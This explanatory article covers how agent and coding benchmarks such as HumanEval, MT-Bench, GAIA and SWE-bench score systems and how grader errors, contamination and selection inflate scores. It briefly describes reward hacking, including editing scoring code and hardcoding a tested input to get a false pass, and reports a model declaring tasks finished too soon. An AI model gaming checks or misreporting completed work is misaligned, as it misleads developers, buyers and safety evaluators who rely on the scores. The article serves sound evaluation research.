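# Agent and code benchmarks: what their scores measure and how optimising for them shapes model behaviour

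## What a benchmark score is and who relies on it

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring a system's work on them. The tasks may involve solving school mathematics problems, responding to requests for advice, answering questions that need a web search or fixing faults in real software. The score is most often the share of tasks the system got right. Developers of language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT, use these scores to compare models. Many of the benchmarks they now quote test agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps, running commands and opening files.

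People care about a benchmark score because it stands for an ability they want to know about. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, call that ability the phenomenon, and describe a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent it. In GSM8K, a set of word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school questions, and the metric is whether the answer exactly matches the stored one. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a score reflects the ability it is said to measure. A score can lack validity without showing any sign of it, for instance when a model gives the right answers from memory. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the articles presented evidence of construct validity, and fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks.

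### One task, from issue to score

SWE-bench, a benchmark for repairing software, is an example of how a score is produced. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built it from 2,294 tasks in the public records of 12 software projects written in Python. Each task began as an issue, which is a user's bug report or feature request on GitHub, where the projects keep their code. A human developer had already resolved each issue and changed the project's tests in the process. The developer's code change is the *gold patch*, or reference solution. A patch is a file that lists the lines to remove and add.

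OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reproduces one of these tasks as an example of a good one. It comes from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A user had found that the function `kernS`, which turns text into a formula, crashed on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)` because the code tried to read a variable called `kern` before assigning it a value. The agent receives the user's report and the repository (the project's whole folder of code) as it stood before the fix, but not the tests.

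A model on its own only produces text, so it needs a *scaffold*, the software around it that supplies tools, prompts and repeated turns. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a simple scaffold that the research organisation uses for its own runs. The model takes one action, such as running a command or editing a file, then sees the output and a reminder of how much text it may still process, and takes the next. To fix the `kernS` bug, a sensible agent would run the reported line, see it crash, find the function, repair it and run the line again. In the median SWE-bench task, the issue has 140 words and the gold patch changes about 15 lines in a repository of some 400,000, so a good part of the work is finding the code to change.

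The agent then submits its edit as a patch to the *grader*, the program, model or person that decides whether a piece of work passes. Here the grader is a program that resets a copy of the repository to its state before the fix, installs it, adds the project's tests, applies the agent's patch and runs the tests. These are called *hidden tests* because the system being tested is not meant to see them. The fail-to-pass tests failed before the human fix and passed after it. In the SymPy task, one of them checks that `kernS` converts the reported input into the right formula. The pass-to-pass tests passed both before and after the fix, and they catch patches that break something else. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests.

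The grader marks the task as resolved only if every test on both lists passes. A missing test counts as a failure, and so does a patch that the grader cannot apply even after an automatic attempt to repair it. A patch that fixes the crash but breaks one older function scores zero, the same as no patch. The *resolve rate* is the share of tasks that a system resolves. Claude 2, the best model that Jimenez and colleagues tried in their main setting, resolved 1.96% of tasks, or about 45.

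That percentage measures a model and a scaffold together, so it can rise without any change to the model. According to OpenAI, GPT-4 scored 2.7% on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench, with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a better one.

### When the grader is wrong

Passing the tests and fixing the bug are different things, and they can come apart in either direction.

| | Grader accepts the work | Grader rejects the work |
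|---|---|---|
| **Work is correct and complete** | True pass | *False fail*: for example, the fix works but uses a different function name from the one in the tests |
| **Work is wrong or incomplete** | *False pass*: for example, the fix handles only the one input that the tests try | True fail |

The SymPy task could produce a false pass if an agent added a line that recognises the exact text `(2*x)/(x-1)` and returns the expected formula. The new check and the old tests would pass, but similar inputs would still crash. OpenAI gives an example of a false fail from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. The issue reports that the library ignores an option called `copy`. The hidden test passes only if the code prints a deprecation warning with the exact wording the developers agreed on in a discussion the agent never sees, so an agent that only made the option work would fail.

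Some arithmetic shows what such errors do to a score. Let *t* be the share of tasks on which a system's work is really correct, *a* the share of correct work that the grader rejects, and *b* the share of incorrect work that it accepts. The score is then

*s* = *t*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *t*)*b*.

Suppose a grader fails 10% of correct solutions (*a*) and passes 20% of incorrect ones (*b*). A system that is right on 90% of tasks then scores 83%, and one that is right on 10% scores 27%. False fails lower the first score and false passes raise the second, so a real gap of 80 points shrinks to 56. If a system is right on two thirds of tasks, the errors cancel and its score is exactly correct, even though the grader has misjudged about 13% of the work. A plausible total is therefore poor evidence that the grader works.

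Even faultless tests can give a misleading score if the system did not work out the answer itself. *Contamination* is the presence of benchmark tasks or solutions in a model's training data. SWE-bench is exposed to it because its tasks come from public code. *Run-time retrieval* occurs when an agent finds the existing solution during the test, on the web or in the files supplied. Epoch AI guards against this by cutting off the network and deleting the part of the repository's history that contains the human fix. *Reward hacking* is the wider term for gaining the score or training reward without doing the intended task, for instance by editing the scoring code. Writing in 2025 about models that cheat on evaluations, the US standards agency NIST judges such cases by what the evaluator intended. The measurement is unsound whether or not the model broke a stated rule or understood that it was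 breaking one.

Much work, such as an essay or a piece of advice, can't be graded by running a test. A benchmark may instead use human raters or a *model judge*, a language model that grades another model's answers. Exact matching is still the most common method. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 81.3% used it at least in part, while 17.1% used model judges and 13.0% used human ratings.

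### How a score acts on a model

The grader's two error rates depend partly on the system being graded, although the formula above treats them as fixed. A system that has learned what kind of wrong work the grader lets through will produce more of it, and *b* will rise. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which states that a measure stops measuring well when it becomes a target. The law doesn't specify how quickly this happens, and a model can improve at both the test and the underlying work. How much it improves at each depends partly on which of three routes the score takes to reach the model.

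The most direct way to optimise for a benchmark is to train on similar tasks. Jimenez and colleagues released 19,000 training tasks along with SWE-bench, taken from 37 other projects to keep the test tasks out, and trained two models to imitate the human fixes. Developers can also use *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, in which an automatic check, such as a test suite, determines which of a model's attempts the training makes more likely. An incorrect solution that passes the check earns the same reward as a correct one.

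Reinforcement learning can raise benchmark scores substantially. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, reports in *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) that applying it to Kimi K3, a model that had already had a great deal of such training for coding, added another five to six points on many benchmarks. Ten weeks later, *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026) reported rises from 24.1 to 41.3 on FrontierCode 2.0 and from 24.2 to 50.0 on Terminal-Bench 4.1. Performance on tasks held out of training also rose steadily, which is some evidence of a real gain in ability.

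In the same results, which model scores higher depends on the benchmark. Kimi K3.1, a newer version of the model Cognition started from, beats SWE-2.1 on Terminal-Bench by 59.7 to 50.0 but loses to it on FrontierCode by 19.9 to 41.3. FrontierCode is Cognition's own benchmark, but Cognition may not have trained towards it, since a company that builds a test around the work it cares about would expect to do well on it anyway. Still, a buyer who saw only one of the two results would get the wrong idea of which model is better in general.

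Selection can also inflate a score, even if nobody trains on anything like the test. A training run produces many versions of a model, and a developer who picks the highest scorer is partly selecting for luck. On 500 tasks, a system with a true success rate of 80% has a standard error of about 1.8 points. The best of ten equally good versions whose scores vary independently by that much will score nearly 83% on average. Versions of one model tend to solve the same tasks, so the real effect is likely to be smaller, but it is always upwards. Jimenez and colleagues avoided this by choosing among saved versions by their error on 100 held-out examples and keeping the test set for the final measurement.

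Scores also influence what people work on next. Bean and colleagues say that benchmarks help determine which improvements count as useful, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* lists distorted research priorities among the harms of a flawed benchmark. This influence is the hardest to detect. If a laboratory spends a year on Python bug fixes because SWE-bench consists of them, it has leaked no answers and broken no rule, so a search for contamination would find nothing. But its models may be better at fixing Python bugs than at the rest of software engineering, which people often take the score to represent as well.

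The pressure eventually drives each benchmark to *saturation*, the point at which leading systems score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them. Saturation can happen quickly. On the public part of SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, the pass rate of leading models rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

### Who relies on the scores

Developers put benchmark scores at the front of their announcements. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for a model released in September 2026, says in its opening lines that the model "saturates" two benchmarks, scoring 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a security benchmark. Such scores can be accurate and still leave out much of what a user will notice. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reported that when OpenAI released the successor, GPT-6.2,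 in November, early testers complained that it got into unproductive loops and declared tasks finished too soon, despite impressive benchmark results. OpenAI replied that some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements.

Buyers can turn to independent rankings, which list scores alongside prices. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol is level with the older GPT-6 Astra on a combined index and costs about 15% as much per task. This comparison is very useful to a company choosing a model to run thousands of times a day, provided its own work resembles the tests behind the index.

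Laboratories also use scores to judge how dangerous a model is. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks capabilities that could cause catastrophic harm, and it says that its coding evaluations inform its decisions on deployment and safety. In 2024 it used SWE-bench and several other evaluations to decide whether a model had reached the "Medium" risk level for acting autonomously. The practice has since grown. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the November release, has separate sections for the evaluations behind its ratings in biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that Astra received the "High" rating for self-improvement, while Sol, released the same day, fell below it.

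Outside organisations also rely on benchmark scores. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, added SWE-Bench Pro to its public dashboard to monitor capabilities and ground discussions of safety, according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. OpenAI once recommended SWE-Bench Pro but later withdrew the recommendation, as it had already done with SWE-bench Verified, its own cleaned-up selection of 500 SWE-bench tasks.

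Scoring errors affect these users differently. A false pass makes the developer's model look better at launch and costs the buyer money. In a safety assessment, a false fail is often worse because it makes a model look less capable than it is. A weak scaffold has the same effect. OpenAI reworked SWE-bench in 2024 after finding that the original systematically underestimated models. Whether a benchmark is "too easy" or "too strict" therefore depends on the decision it is used to make.

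Whatever the decision, the checks on a score have a natural order. The scoring rule comes first because it defines a pass. The tests come next, since they may accept wrong work or reject correct work. If the tests are sound, the next checks are whether the model already had the answer and whether it could access the grader and change its own score. Scores from model judges and human votes need a separate examination because there are no tests to inspect. Comparing two leaderboard entries is worthwhile only after these checks. The effects of training and selection for scores on a model's behaviour have to be studied in the model itself, and the findings are also relevant to building and repairing benchmarks.

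## What HumanEval, MT-Bench, GAIA and SWE-bench ask for and how they score it

HumanEval and SWE-bench run tests on code, GAIA compares a short answer with a stored one, and MT-Bench has a language model rate each reply from 1 to 10. All four date from 2021 to 2023. Some are now too easy for leading models, but newer benchmarks still use the same kinds of scoring rules.

### HumanEval: short functions and unit tests

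In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced HumanEval to test Codex, an OpenAI model they had trained further on public GitHub code. Each of its 164 problems gives the model the first line of a Python function, which sets the function's name and inputs, and a short description of what the function should do. The model writes the rest. The team wrote the problems by hand because Codex had trained on a large part of GitHub, where answers to existing exercises were easy to find. For example, more than ten public repositories held solutions to problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site.

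One problem, which can be solved in one line of code, is to add up the odd numbers at even positions in a list. Python counts positions from zero, so in the list [5, 8, 7, 1] the even positions hold 5 and 7, and the answer is 12.

The grader runs the model's function against unit tests, which call it with particular inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Each problem has 7.7 tests on average, and the function has to pass them all. Earlier work often compared a program's text with a reference solution instead, but two programs can look different and do the same thing. When Chen and colleagues tried a standard measure of textual overlap on Codex's output, wrong programs often scored higher than right ones.

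A model that generates code with some randomness may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. HumanEval scores therefore take the form pass@*k*, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts passes. To estimate it for one problem, the evaluator generates *n* attempts, counts the number *c* that pass, and calculates

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the chance that *k* attempts drawn from the *n* are all failures. The benchmark score is the average over the 164 problems. Chen and colleagues used 200 attempts per problem, since an estimate from only *k* attempts varies a lot from run to run.

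Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a problem and three pass. Seven of the ten fail, so pass@1 is 1 − 7/10 = 0.30. There are 252 ways to choose five of the attempts, and 21 of them contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252 = 0.917. Treating 0.30 as the success rate and calculating 1 − 0.7⁵ gives 0.832 instead. Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut underestimates pass@*k* on average.

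The score depends heavily on *k*. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt and 70.2% with a hundred. One of the harder problems asks for a function to undo a simple letter-shifting code. A single attempt at it had a 0.5% chance of passing, so at least one of a hundred independent attempts would pass about 39% of the time.

Chen and colleagues describe pass@*k* as choosing the best attempt with the help of an oracle that knows the tests. A programmer who wants one suggestion from an autocomplete tool has no such oracle. They measured the difference an oracle makes on Codex-S, a version of Codex with extra training on correct functions. At least one of its hundred attempts passed on 77.5% of problems, but the attempt to which the model gave the highest average probability passed on only 44.5%.

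Pass@*k* also does not measure reliability. In the example with three passes in ten attempts, pass@2 is 53%, while the chance that two attempts both pass is about 7%.

HumanEval gives no credit for code that is easy to read or maintain. Because every function stands alone, it also doesn't test whether a model can navigate an existing project. It has so few tests that some wrong functions pass (see the next section). By 2024 the best general-purpose models were solving about 90% of the problems at the first attempt, and the benchmark is now saturated.

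### MT-Bench: conversations and a mark out of ten

MT-Bench covers open-ended requests, such as writing a travel article, that unit tests can't grade. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues introduced it in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) after noticing that users strongly preferred chatbots trained on conversations to the raw models they were built on, while the usual knowledge tests hardly distinguished the two.

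MT-Bench has 80 two-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, information extraction, reasoning, mathematics, coding, science and technology, and the humanities and social sciences. In one writing question, the user asks for an engaging blog post about a trip to Hawaii, then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. In a mathematics question, the user gives *f*(*x*) = 4*x*³ − 9*x* − 14 and asks for *f*(2), then for the *x* at which *f*(*x*) = 0. Since *f*(2) is 0, a model that answered the first turn correctly can reuse that result to answer the second.

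The judge in the original work is GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time. It is instructed to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. It writes a short explanation and then gives a rating from 1 to 10. For the second turn, the judge sees the whole conversation and focuses on the second reply. It can also receive a reference answer, such as the solution to a mathematics problem. The MT-Bench score is the average of all 160 ratings.

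Under that average, a model rated 9 on every first turn and 5 on every follow-up scores 7, the same as a model rated 7 throughout, although a user would soon notice that the first model gets worse whenever they ask for a change. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that they combine accuracy, relevance and creativity into one number and largely neglect safety. The judge model can check the facts in a reply only against what it learned in training and the reference answer, if there is one.

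"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" reports the effect of training LLaMA-7B, a small base model from Meta, on about 3,000 selected conversations. Its MT-Bench score rose from 2.74 to 5.95, while its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, rose only from 35.2 to 37.3. The training taught the model a style of answering that GPT-4 rates highly, but very little else that MMLU could detect. The change in style is useful because clear replies help users more than rambling ones, but a buyer would be badly wrong to take the doubled MT-Bench score as a sign of doubled knowledge.

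The scores also depend on the judge model. Zheng and colleagues expect absolute ratings to shift if the judge changes, so an 8 from GPT-4 may not mean the same as an 8 from a newer judge. Judge models also have biases, such as favouring long answers, which a later section covers.

GPT-4 scored 8.99 out of 10 in the paper that introduced MT-Bench, which left later models only about one point to gain. The benchmark is of little use for comparing today's leading models, but many other benchmarks now also use models as judges.

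### GAIA: many steps to one short answer

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) tests assistants that search the web and use tools, without relying on a judge to score them. Its questions take many steps to answer, but each has one short, factual answer that a program can check. People find the questions tedious rather than difficult. Human annotators answered 92% correctly, while GPT-4 answered 15% correctly, even with suitable plugins picked for it by hand.

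GAIA has 466 questions at three levels of difficulty, which roughly correspond to the number of steps and tools the human annotators used.

| Level | Questions | Typical work | Human score | Average human time | GPT-4 with plugins (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | At most one tool and about five steps | 93.9% | 6.8 minutes | 30.3% |
| 2 | 245 | Roughly five to ten steps with several tools | 91.8% | 10.5 minutes | 9.7% |
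| 3 | 75 | Any number of steps and tools | 87.3% | 17.7 minutes | 0% |

A Level 1 question in GAIA asks how many people actually enrolled in a clinical trial on *H. pylori* in acne patients between January and May 2018, according to the US National Institutes of Health website. The answer is 90. The question's author took eight minutes to find it, mostly clicking through search results. A Level 3 question starts from a NASA photograph of two astronauts. The assistant has to identify the one who appears smaller, find that person's astronaut group, and work out which member of the group spent the least time in space and for how many minutes, excluding anyone who never flew. The answer is "White; 5876".

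GAIA grades answers by what Mialon and colleagues call quasi exact match. A standard prompt tells the assistant to finish with a number, a few words or a list, and to avoid units and abbreviations unless the question asks for them. The grader standardises the answer's format according to its type and compares it with the stored answer, so "Orange, White" matches "orange, white". There is no partial credit, so an assistant that does all the research on the astronauts but gives an answer that is off by one minute scores zero.

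An exact scoring rule needs questions with only one right answer, and these take a long time to write. Two additional annotators independently answered each of GAIA's 623 draft questions. Only 68% of the drafts were sound as written, and only 47% at Level 3. The team repaired or removed the rest, and estimated that each question took about two hours of work.

GAIA's scoring doesn't depend on how the assistant reached its answer. Mialon and colleagues chose not to grade the method because many routes can lead to the right answer and there is no simple way to mark them. One question asks in which city a set of Vietnamese insect specimens, described in a 2010 paper, ended up. GPT-4 with web browsing correctly answered "Saint Petersburg" after a search returned the paper's title, which contains the city's name. An assistant that had read the whole paper or remembered the answer from training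 would have received the same mark. GPT-4 without tools got some of the web questions right, mostly from memory.

Lucky guesses also count, and some answers are easier to guess than others. Nobody is likely to guess an answer like 5,876 minutes. But the answer to a puzzle about a broken Rubik's cube is the two colours on a missing piece. The cube has 12 two-coloured pieces, so a random choice of one is right one time in 12.

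GAIA also doesn't grade sources. Mialon and colleagues note that a real user would ask a vaguer question, and that a useful assistant would cite its sources or pick the most trustworthy one, but they left this aside because it is difficult to grade. This is a serious omission for many users, who can't rely on an answer they have no way to check. All the questions are in English, and many rely on English web pages.

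The GAIA team published 166 questions with their answers and the annotators' notes. It withheld the answers to the other 300 questions to run a leaderboard. This makes it harder to train on the answers by accident, but it's a weaker defence against deliberate cheating because the questions are easy for people. At the average human speed, one person could answer all 300 in about 50 hours.

A GAIA score should therefore be reported with the part it comes from and the number of attempts the system had. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which ran many models through the same agent software, used the public part, which it counts as 165 questions. Its best result was 64.8%, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. *JoyAgent-JDGenie* (2025), a report on an agent system, instead uses the chance that at least one of *N* runs is correct as its main measure. This is the same measure as HumanEval's pass@*k*,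 and it has the same drawback that a user who doesn't know the answer can't tell which run is correct.

Researchers still use GAIA. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) ran 27 Level 1 questions to study how much results vary, in a version that includes a model from March 2026. The same system can get a question right on one run and wrong on the next because it relies on live search results and long chains of steps. Mialon and colleagues also expected the benchmark to degrade over time as web pages change or disappear. The 64.8% figure is from 2025 and is a poor guide to how much room for improvement GAIA leaves current models.

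### SWE-bench: real issues and the project's own tests

Like HumanEval, SWE-bench grades code by running tests, but it uses whole software projects. Jimenez and colleagues started with about 90,000 pull requests (code changes that developers propose to a project) from 12 Python repositories. They kept the accepted ones that resolved a reported issue and changed the project's test files. They then ran the tests before and after each change, and dropped the task if no test went from failing to passing or if the code wouldn't install or run. This left 2,294 tasks.

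The filter guarantees that each task has at least one fail-to-pass test for the new behaviour. Developers wrote these tests and the pass-to-pass tests to check their own code rather than for the benchmark. They often knew exactly what the fix looked like, so a test may require a detail that the issue never mentions. In 60% of tasks, a single fail-to-pass test determines whether the new behaviour counts as correct.

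One SWE-bench task comes from Sphinx, a program that produces documentation. A user had reported that the heading "Other Parameters" was formatted wrongly when a certain setting was on. SWE-Llama, a model that Jimenez and colleagues had trained for the benchmark, edited the right function but made it behave as if the setting were always on. One of the tests ran with the setting off and failed, so the task counted as unresolved.

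The early scores were low partly because of the set-up. Claude 2, which resolved 1.96% of tasks, couldn't explore the repository as a modern agent does. Instead, a search program chose files and pasted them into the prompt. At the length limit that gave Claude 2 its best score, about 65% of the prompts contained none of the files that the human fix had changed. When the researchers supplied exactly those files, Claude 2 resolved 4.8% of tasks.

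Jimenez and colleagues say that tests alone can't guarantee good code, and that models' solutions are often less thorough, efficient or readable than human ones. In the examples they studied, models wrote basic Python and made little use of the project's existing code, while the human fixes often improved the structure and prevented future problems. Claude 2's usable patches changed 19.6 lines on average, against 44.1 in the human fixes for the same tasks. A short patch may well be better than a long one, but the resolve rate can't show whether it is.

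### SWE-bench Verified: the 500 screened tasks

Many of the original tasks were unfair, like the scikit-learn example in the previous section. OpenAI therefore hired 93 Python developers to review 1,699 randomly chosen tasks, with three reviewers per task. The reviewers rated each task from 0 to 3 on two possible faults: an issue that left out information needed to solve it, and fail-to-pass tests that would reject valid solutions. OpenAI used the worst of the three ratings for each fault and removed any task with a 2 or 3 on either.

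By this standard, 38.3% of the tasks had an inadequate description and 61.1% had unfair tests. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks for these and other faults, leaving about 540. It kept as many of the hard ones as possible and drew the rest at random, for a total of 500.

Taking the worst of three ratings is deliberately strict, and OpenAI accepted losing some good tasks in return for more confidence in the rest. If each reviewer independently objected to 10% of good tasks, the three together would remove 27% of them. GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model at the time, resolved 33.2% of Verified tasks, compared with 16% on the original benchmark. Verified has a larger share of easy tasks, but average scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that the review removed impossible tasks.

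The two ratings used for SWE-bench Verified concern false fails. Reviewers could mention in a free comment that a test was easy to cheat, but they didn't systematically look for tests that accept bad work. A task's inclusion in the 500 therefore shows that reviewers thought it was fair to attempt, but is much weaker evidence that a patch which passes is correct.

Most of the tasks are also small. The reviewers estimated that 196 of the 500 would take an experienced engineer less than 15 minutes and only 45 would take more than an hour. According to *One to More, More to One* (2026), a study of training methods for coding agents, 87.0% of the tasks are bug fixes and 86.2% involve changing a single file.

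In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes the decision to remaining faults in the tests and evidence that models had seen solutions in training. Progress had also slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites this reversal, 18 months after Verified's launch, as the most visible case of a wider problem with coding benchmarks.

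Epoch AI labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" but still publishes results on the 484 tasks that work on its own computers. In October 2026, *TestJack* (2026), a study of faults in coding benchmarks, still called Verified the de facto standard for testing coding agents. Verified is probably more useful now for comparing mid-range systems than for ranking the leaders, because the leaders' remaining failures may be due to faults in the benchmark.

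### SWE-Bench Pro: larger tasks with a specification

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) is meant to be a harder version of SWE-bench. Scale AI, a company that supplies data for AI training, collected its 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories. Most published scores are based on the 731 public tasks. Another 276 come from private code that the company bought from start-ups. It has kept the remaining 858 unpublished to check later whether developers have fitted their models to the public set.

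Deng and colleagues left trivial edits out of SWE-bench Pro. The average human solution changes 107.4 lines in 4.1 files, and the tasks cover Go, TypeScript and JavaScript as well as Python. *One to More, More to One* classifies only 47.3% of Pro tasks as bug fixes and finds that 59.2% need changes across several modules.

The grading rule is the same as in SWE-bench, but the agent receives much more information. People rewrote each issue as a clear problem statement and added a list of requirements based on the tests. If the tests call new functions or classes, an interface section lists their names.

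One task comes from Open Library, a project to create a web page for every book. The agent has to add Google Books as a back-up source of book data. The requirements include putting a function called `stage_from_google_books` in a particular file, and logging a warning and skipping the book if Google returns more than one match. Without them, an agent couldn't have guessed the function's name, and a test that calls the function would fail if it had any other name.

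OpenAI's GPT-5 resolved 25.9% of the public tasks with these additions and 8.4% with the problem statement alone. Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 22.7% to 8.2%. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to false fails. That is surely much of the explanation, but the requirements also include design decisions the agent would otherwise have to make, such as what to do about multiple matches, so the task itself is harder without them. The comparison can't separate the two effects.

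A Pro score therefore measures how well an agent carries out a detailed specification. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up doesn't test the ability to resolve ambiguity, which takes up a good part of many engineers' working day, and that a valid solution may still fail the tests. Scores also depend on the budget. GPT-5 scored 41.8% in their main results, where agents had up to 50 turns, but the 25.9% comes from runs that also had a $2 spending limit.

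OpenAI recommended Pro in February 2026 as the replacement for Verified. In July it estimated that about 30% of Pro's tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. A revised release with 642 tasks, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), followed in October. Researchers now use both releases, sometimes in the same study, so a Pro score is hard to interpret without a version number. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026), for example, built 85 of its test cases on the first release and 70 on the second.

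### What each score supports

For each benchmark, the claim that its scoring rule can support is narrower than the one people often make from the score.

| High score on | Claim the score supports | Claim often made from it |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, pass@1 | The model's first attempt at a short, self-contained Python function usually passes a handful of tests | The model can program |
| HumanEval, pass@100 | At least one of 100 attempts usually passes, if someone has the tests to pick it out | The model solves that share of problems |
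| MT-Bench | A particular judge model likes its replies to 80 two-turn questions | Its answers are accurate and people will prefer them |
| GAIA | The system often finds the right short answer to fiddly questions in English, by whatever route | It is a trustworthy research assistant |
| SWE-bench | With a given scaffold, its patches pass the tests for many issues in 12 Python projects, and some of the failures may be the tests' fault | It can't do the tasks it failed |
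| SWE-bench Verified | With a given scaffold, its patches pass the tests on 500 screened and mostly small Python tasks | It can do that share of a software engineer's job |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Within a given budget, it can turn a detailed specification into a larger change that passes the tests | It can take a vague request and deliver a finished feature |

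## Checking whether work that passes is correct and usable

OpenAI points out in its review of SWE-Bench Pro that tests taken from pull requests are meant to validate one specific change. The developer tested the places where the human fix was likely to go wrong, so an agent that solves the problem differently can make mistakes the developer had no reason to test for.

The problem is older than language models. Researchers in automated program repair, which tries to fix bugs without a human programmer, call a patch *plausible* if it passes its tests and *correct* only if it makes the software behave as intended. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) cites a 2015 review in which only 11 of 84 plausible patches for Java bugs were correct.

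A wrong patch can pass the tests because of a *coverage gap*, where no test runs the code the patch affects, or a *semantic blind spot*, where the tests run the code without checking that it does the right thing. Suppose a function should take 20% off a price, and its only test checks that the result for a price of 100 is below 100. A version that returns 20 instead of 80 passes, although the test runs every line. Developers often track coverage, the share of the code their tests run, because a program can measure it. But Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* that coverage shows only that a test reached a line. Catching a wrong output depends on the test's assertions, the statements that compare a result with the expected one.

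### HumanEval with eighty times as many tests

*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) was the first study to measure how far weak tests inflated language models' coding scores. The team built EvalPlus, which generates extra tests, and applied it to HumanEval. ChatGPT used each problem's reference solution to generate about 30 awkward inputs. A program then produced about 1,000 more by making small changes to these, such as adding one to a number or repeating an item in a list. To pass, a model's function had to give the same result as the reference solution on every input. For 83 of the 164 problems, the team also wrote conditions by hand to exclude unfair inputs, such as a negative number where the problem assumes a positive one. The average number of tests per problem rose from 9.6 to 764.1.

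One HumanEval problem is to return the elements that two lists share, in sorted order. ChatGPT's function sorted the shared elements but then turned them into a Python set, which doesn't preserve order. The correct answers in HumanEval's own tests were lists such as [2, 3, 4], and Python happens to list these small numbers in order, so the function passed. When both lists were [6, 8, 1], it returned [8, 1, 6] instead of [1, 6, 8].

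With the extra tests, GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, and the ranking of the models changed. WizardCoder-CodeLlama and ChatGPT had tied at 73.2%, with Phind-CodeLlama at 71.3%. On the new tests, both open models beat ChatGPT. Phind-CodeLlama scored 67.1%, WizardCoder-CodeLlama 64.6% and ChatGPT 63.4%.

Most of the 764 tests were unnecessary. Liu and colleagues tried several ways of choosing a small set that would catch nearly as many errors. One set had about 11 tests per problem, chosen to run every branch of the code that the full set runs. GPT-4 scored 86.0% on it, so it caught few of the errors. GPT-4's score fell to 78.7% on a set of about 14 tests, chosen because they had caught wrong programs from other models. This is good evidence that what a test checks matters more than how much code it runs, and that looking at real failures is a good way to find out what to check.

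Using EvalPlus, Liu and colleagues also found defects in 18 of HumanEval's reference solutions. One solution, a function that checks dates, rejected 31 December 1999 because its author had left out a pair of brackets. None of the original tests included such a date.

### Patches that behave differently from the human fix

SWE-bench runs only the test files that the human developer changed along with the fix, so a patch can break something that other files test and still count as resolved. Wang and colleagues measured the effect on SWE-bench Verified, using all 877 passing patches from three agents (CodeStory, Learn-by-interact and OpenHands). They ran every test file in each project and ignored failures that concerned only coding conventions, such as stray spaces. On average, 7.8% of the patches failed, which lowered the agents' resolve rates by 4.5 percentage points. This check takes little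 effort and needs no new tests.

Wang and colleagues built PatchDiff to look for further errors. It gives a language model the agent's patch and the human fix, and prompts it to write a test that only one of them passes. PatchDiff found such a test for 29.6% of the passing patches.

One of these patches concerns SymPy, the algebra library. A user had reported that creating an ordinary point crashed with the message "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted" when automatic evaluation was off. The human fix corrected the faulty check for imaginary numbers. CodeStory's patch instead skipped the check whenever evaluation was off. Ordinary points worked and the patch passed, but SymPy would also accept a point with an imaginary coordinate in that mode. PatchDiff generated a test that tried to create such a point.

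A patch can differ from the human fix and still be correct, so Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the divergent patches by hand. They judged 22 to be wrong and 4 to be right, and couldn't decide about the other 51. In one undecided case, a user of the plotting library Matplotlib couldn't save a figure with Python's standard tool for storing objects. The agent's patch made saving work but left the figure without its drawing canvas after loading, while the human fix kept the canvas. The user didn't say in the issue which behaviour they needed.

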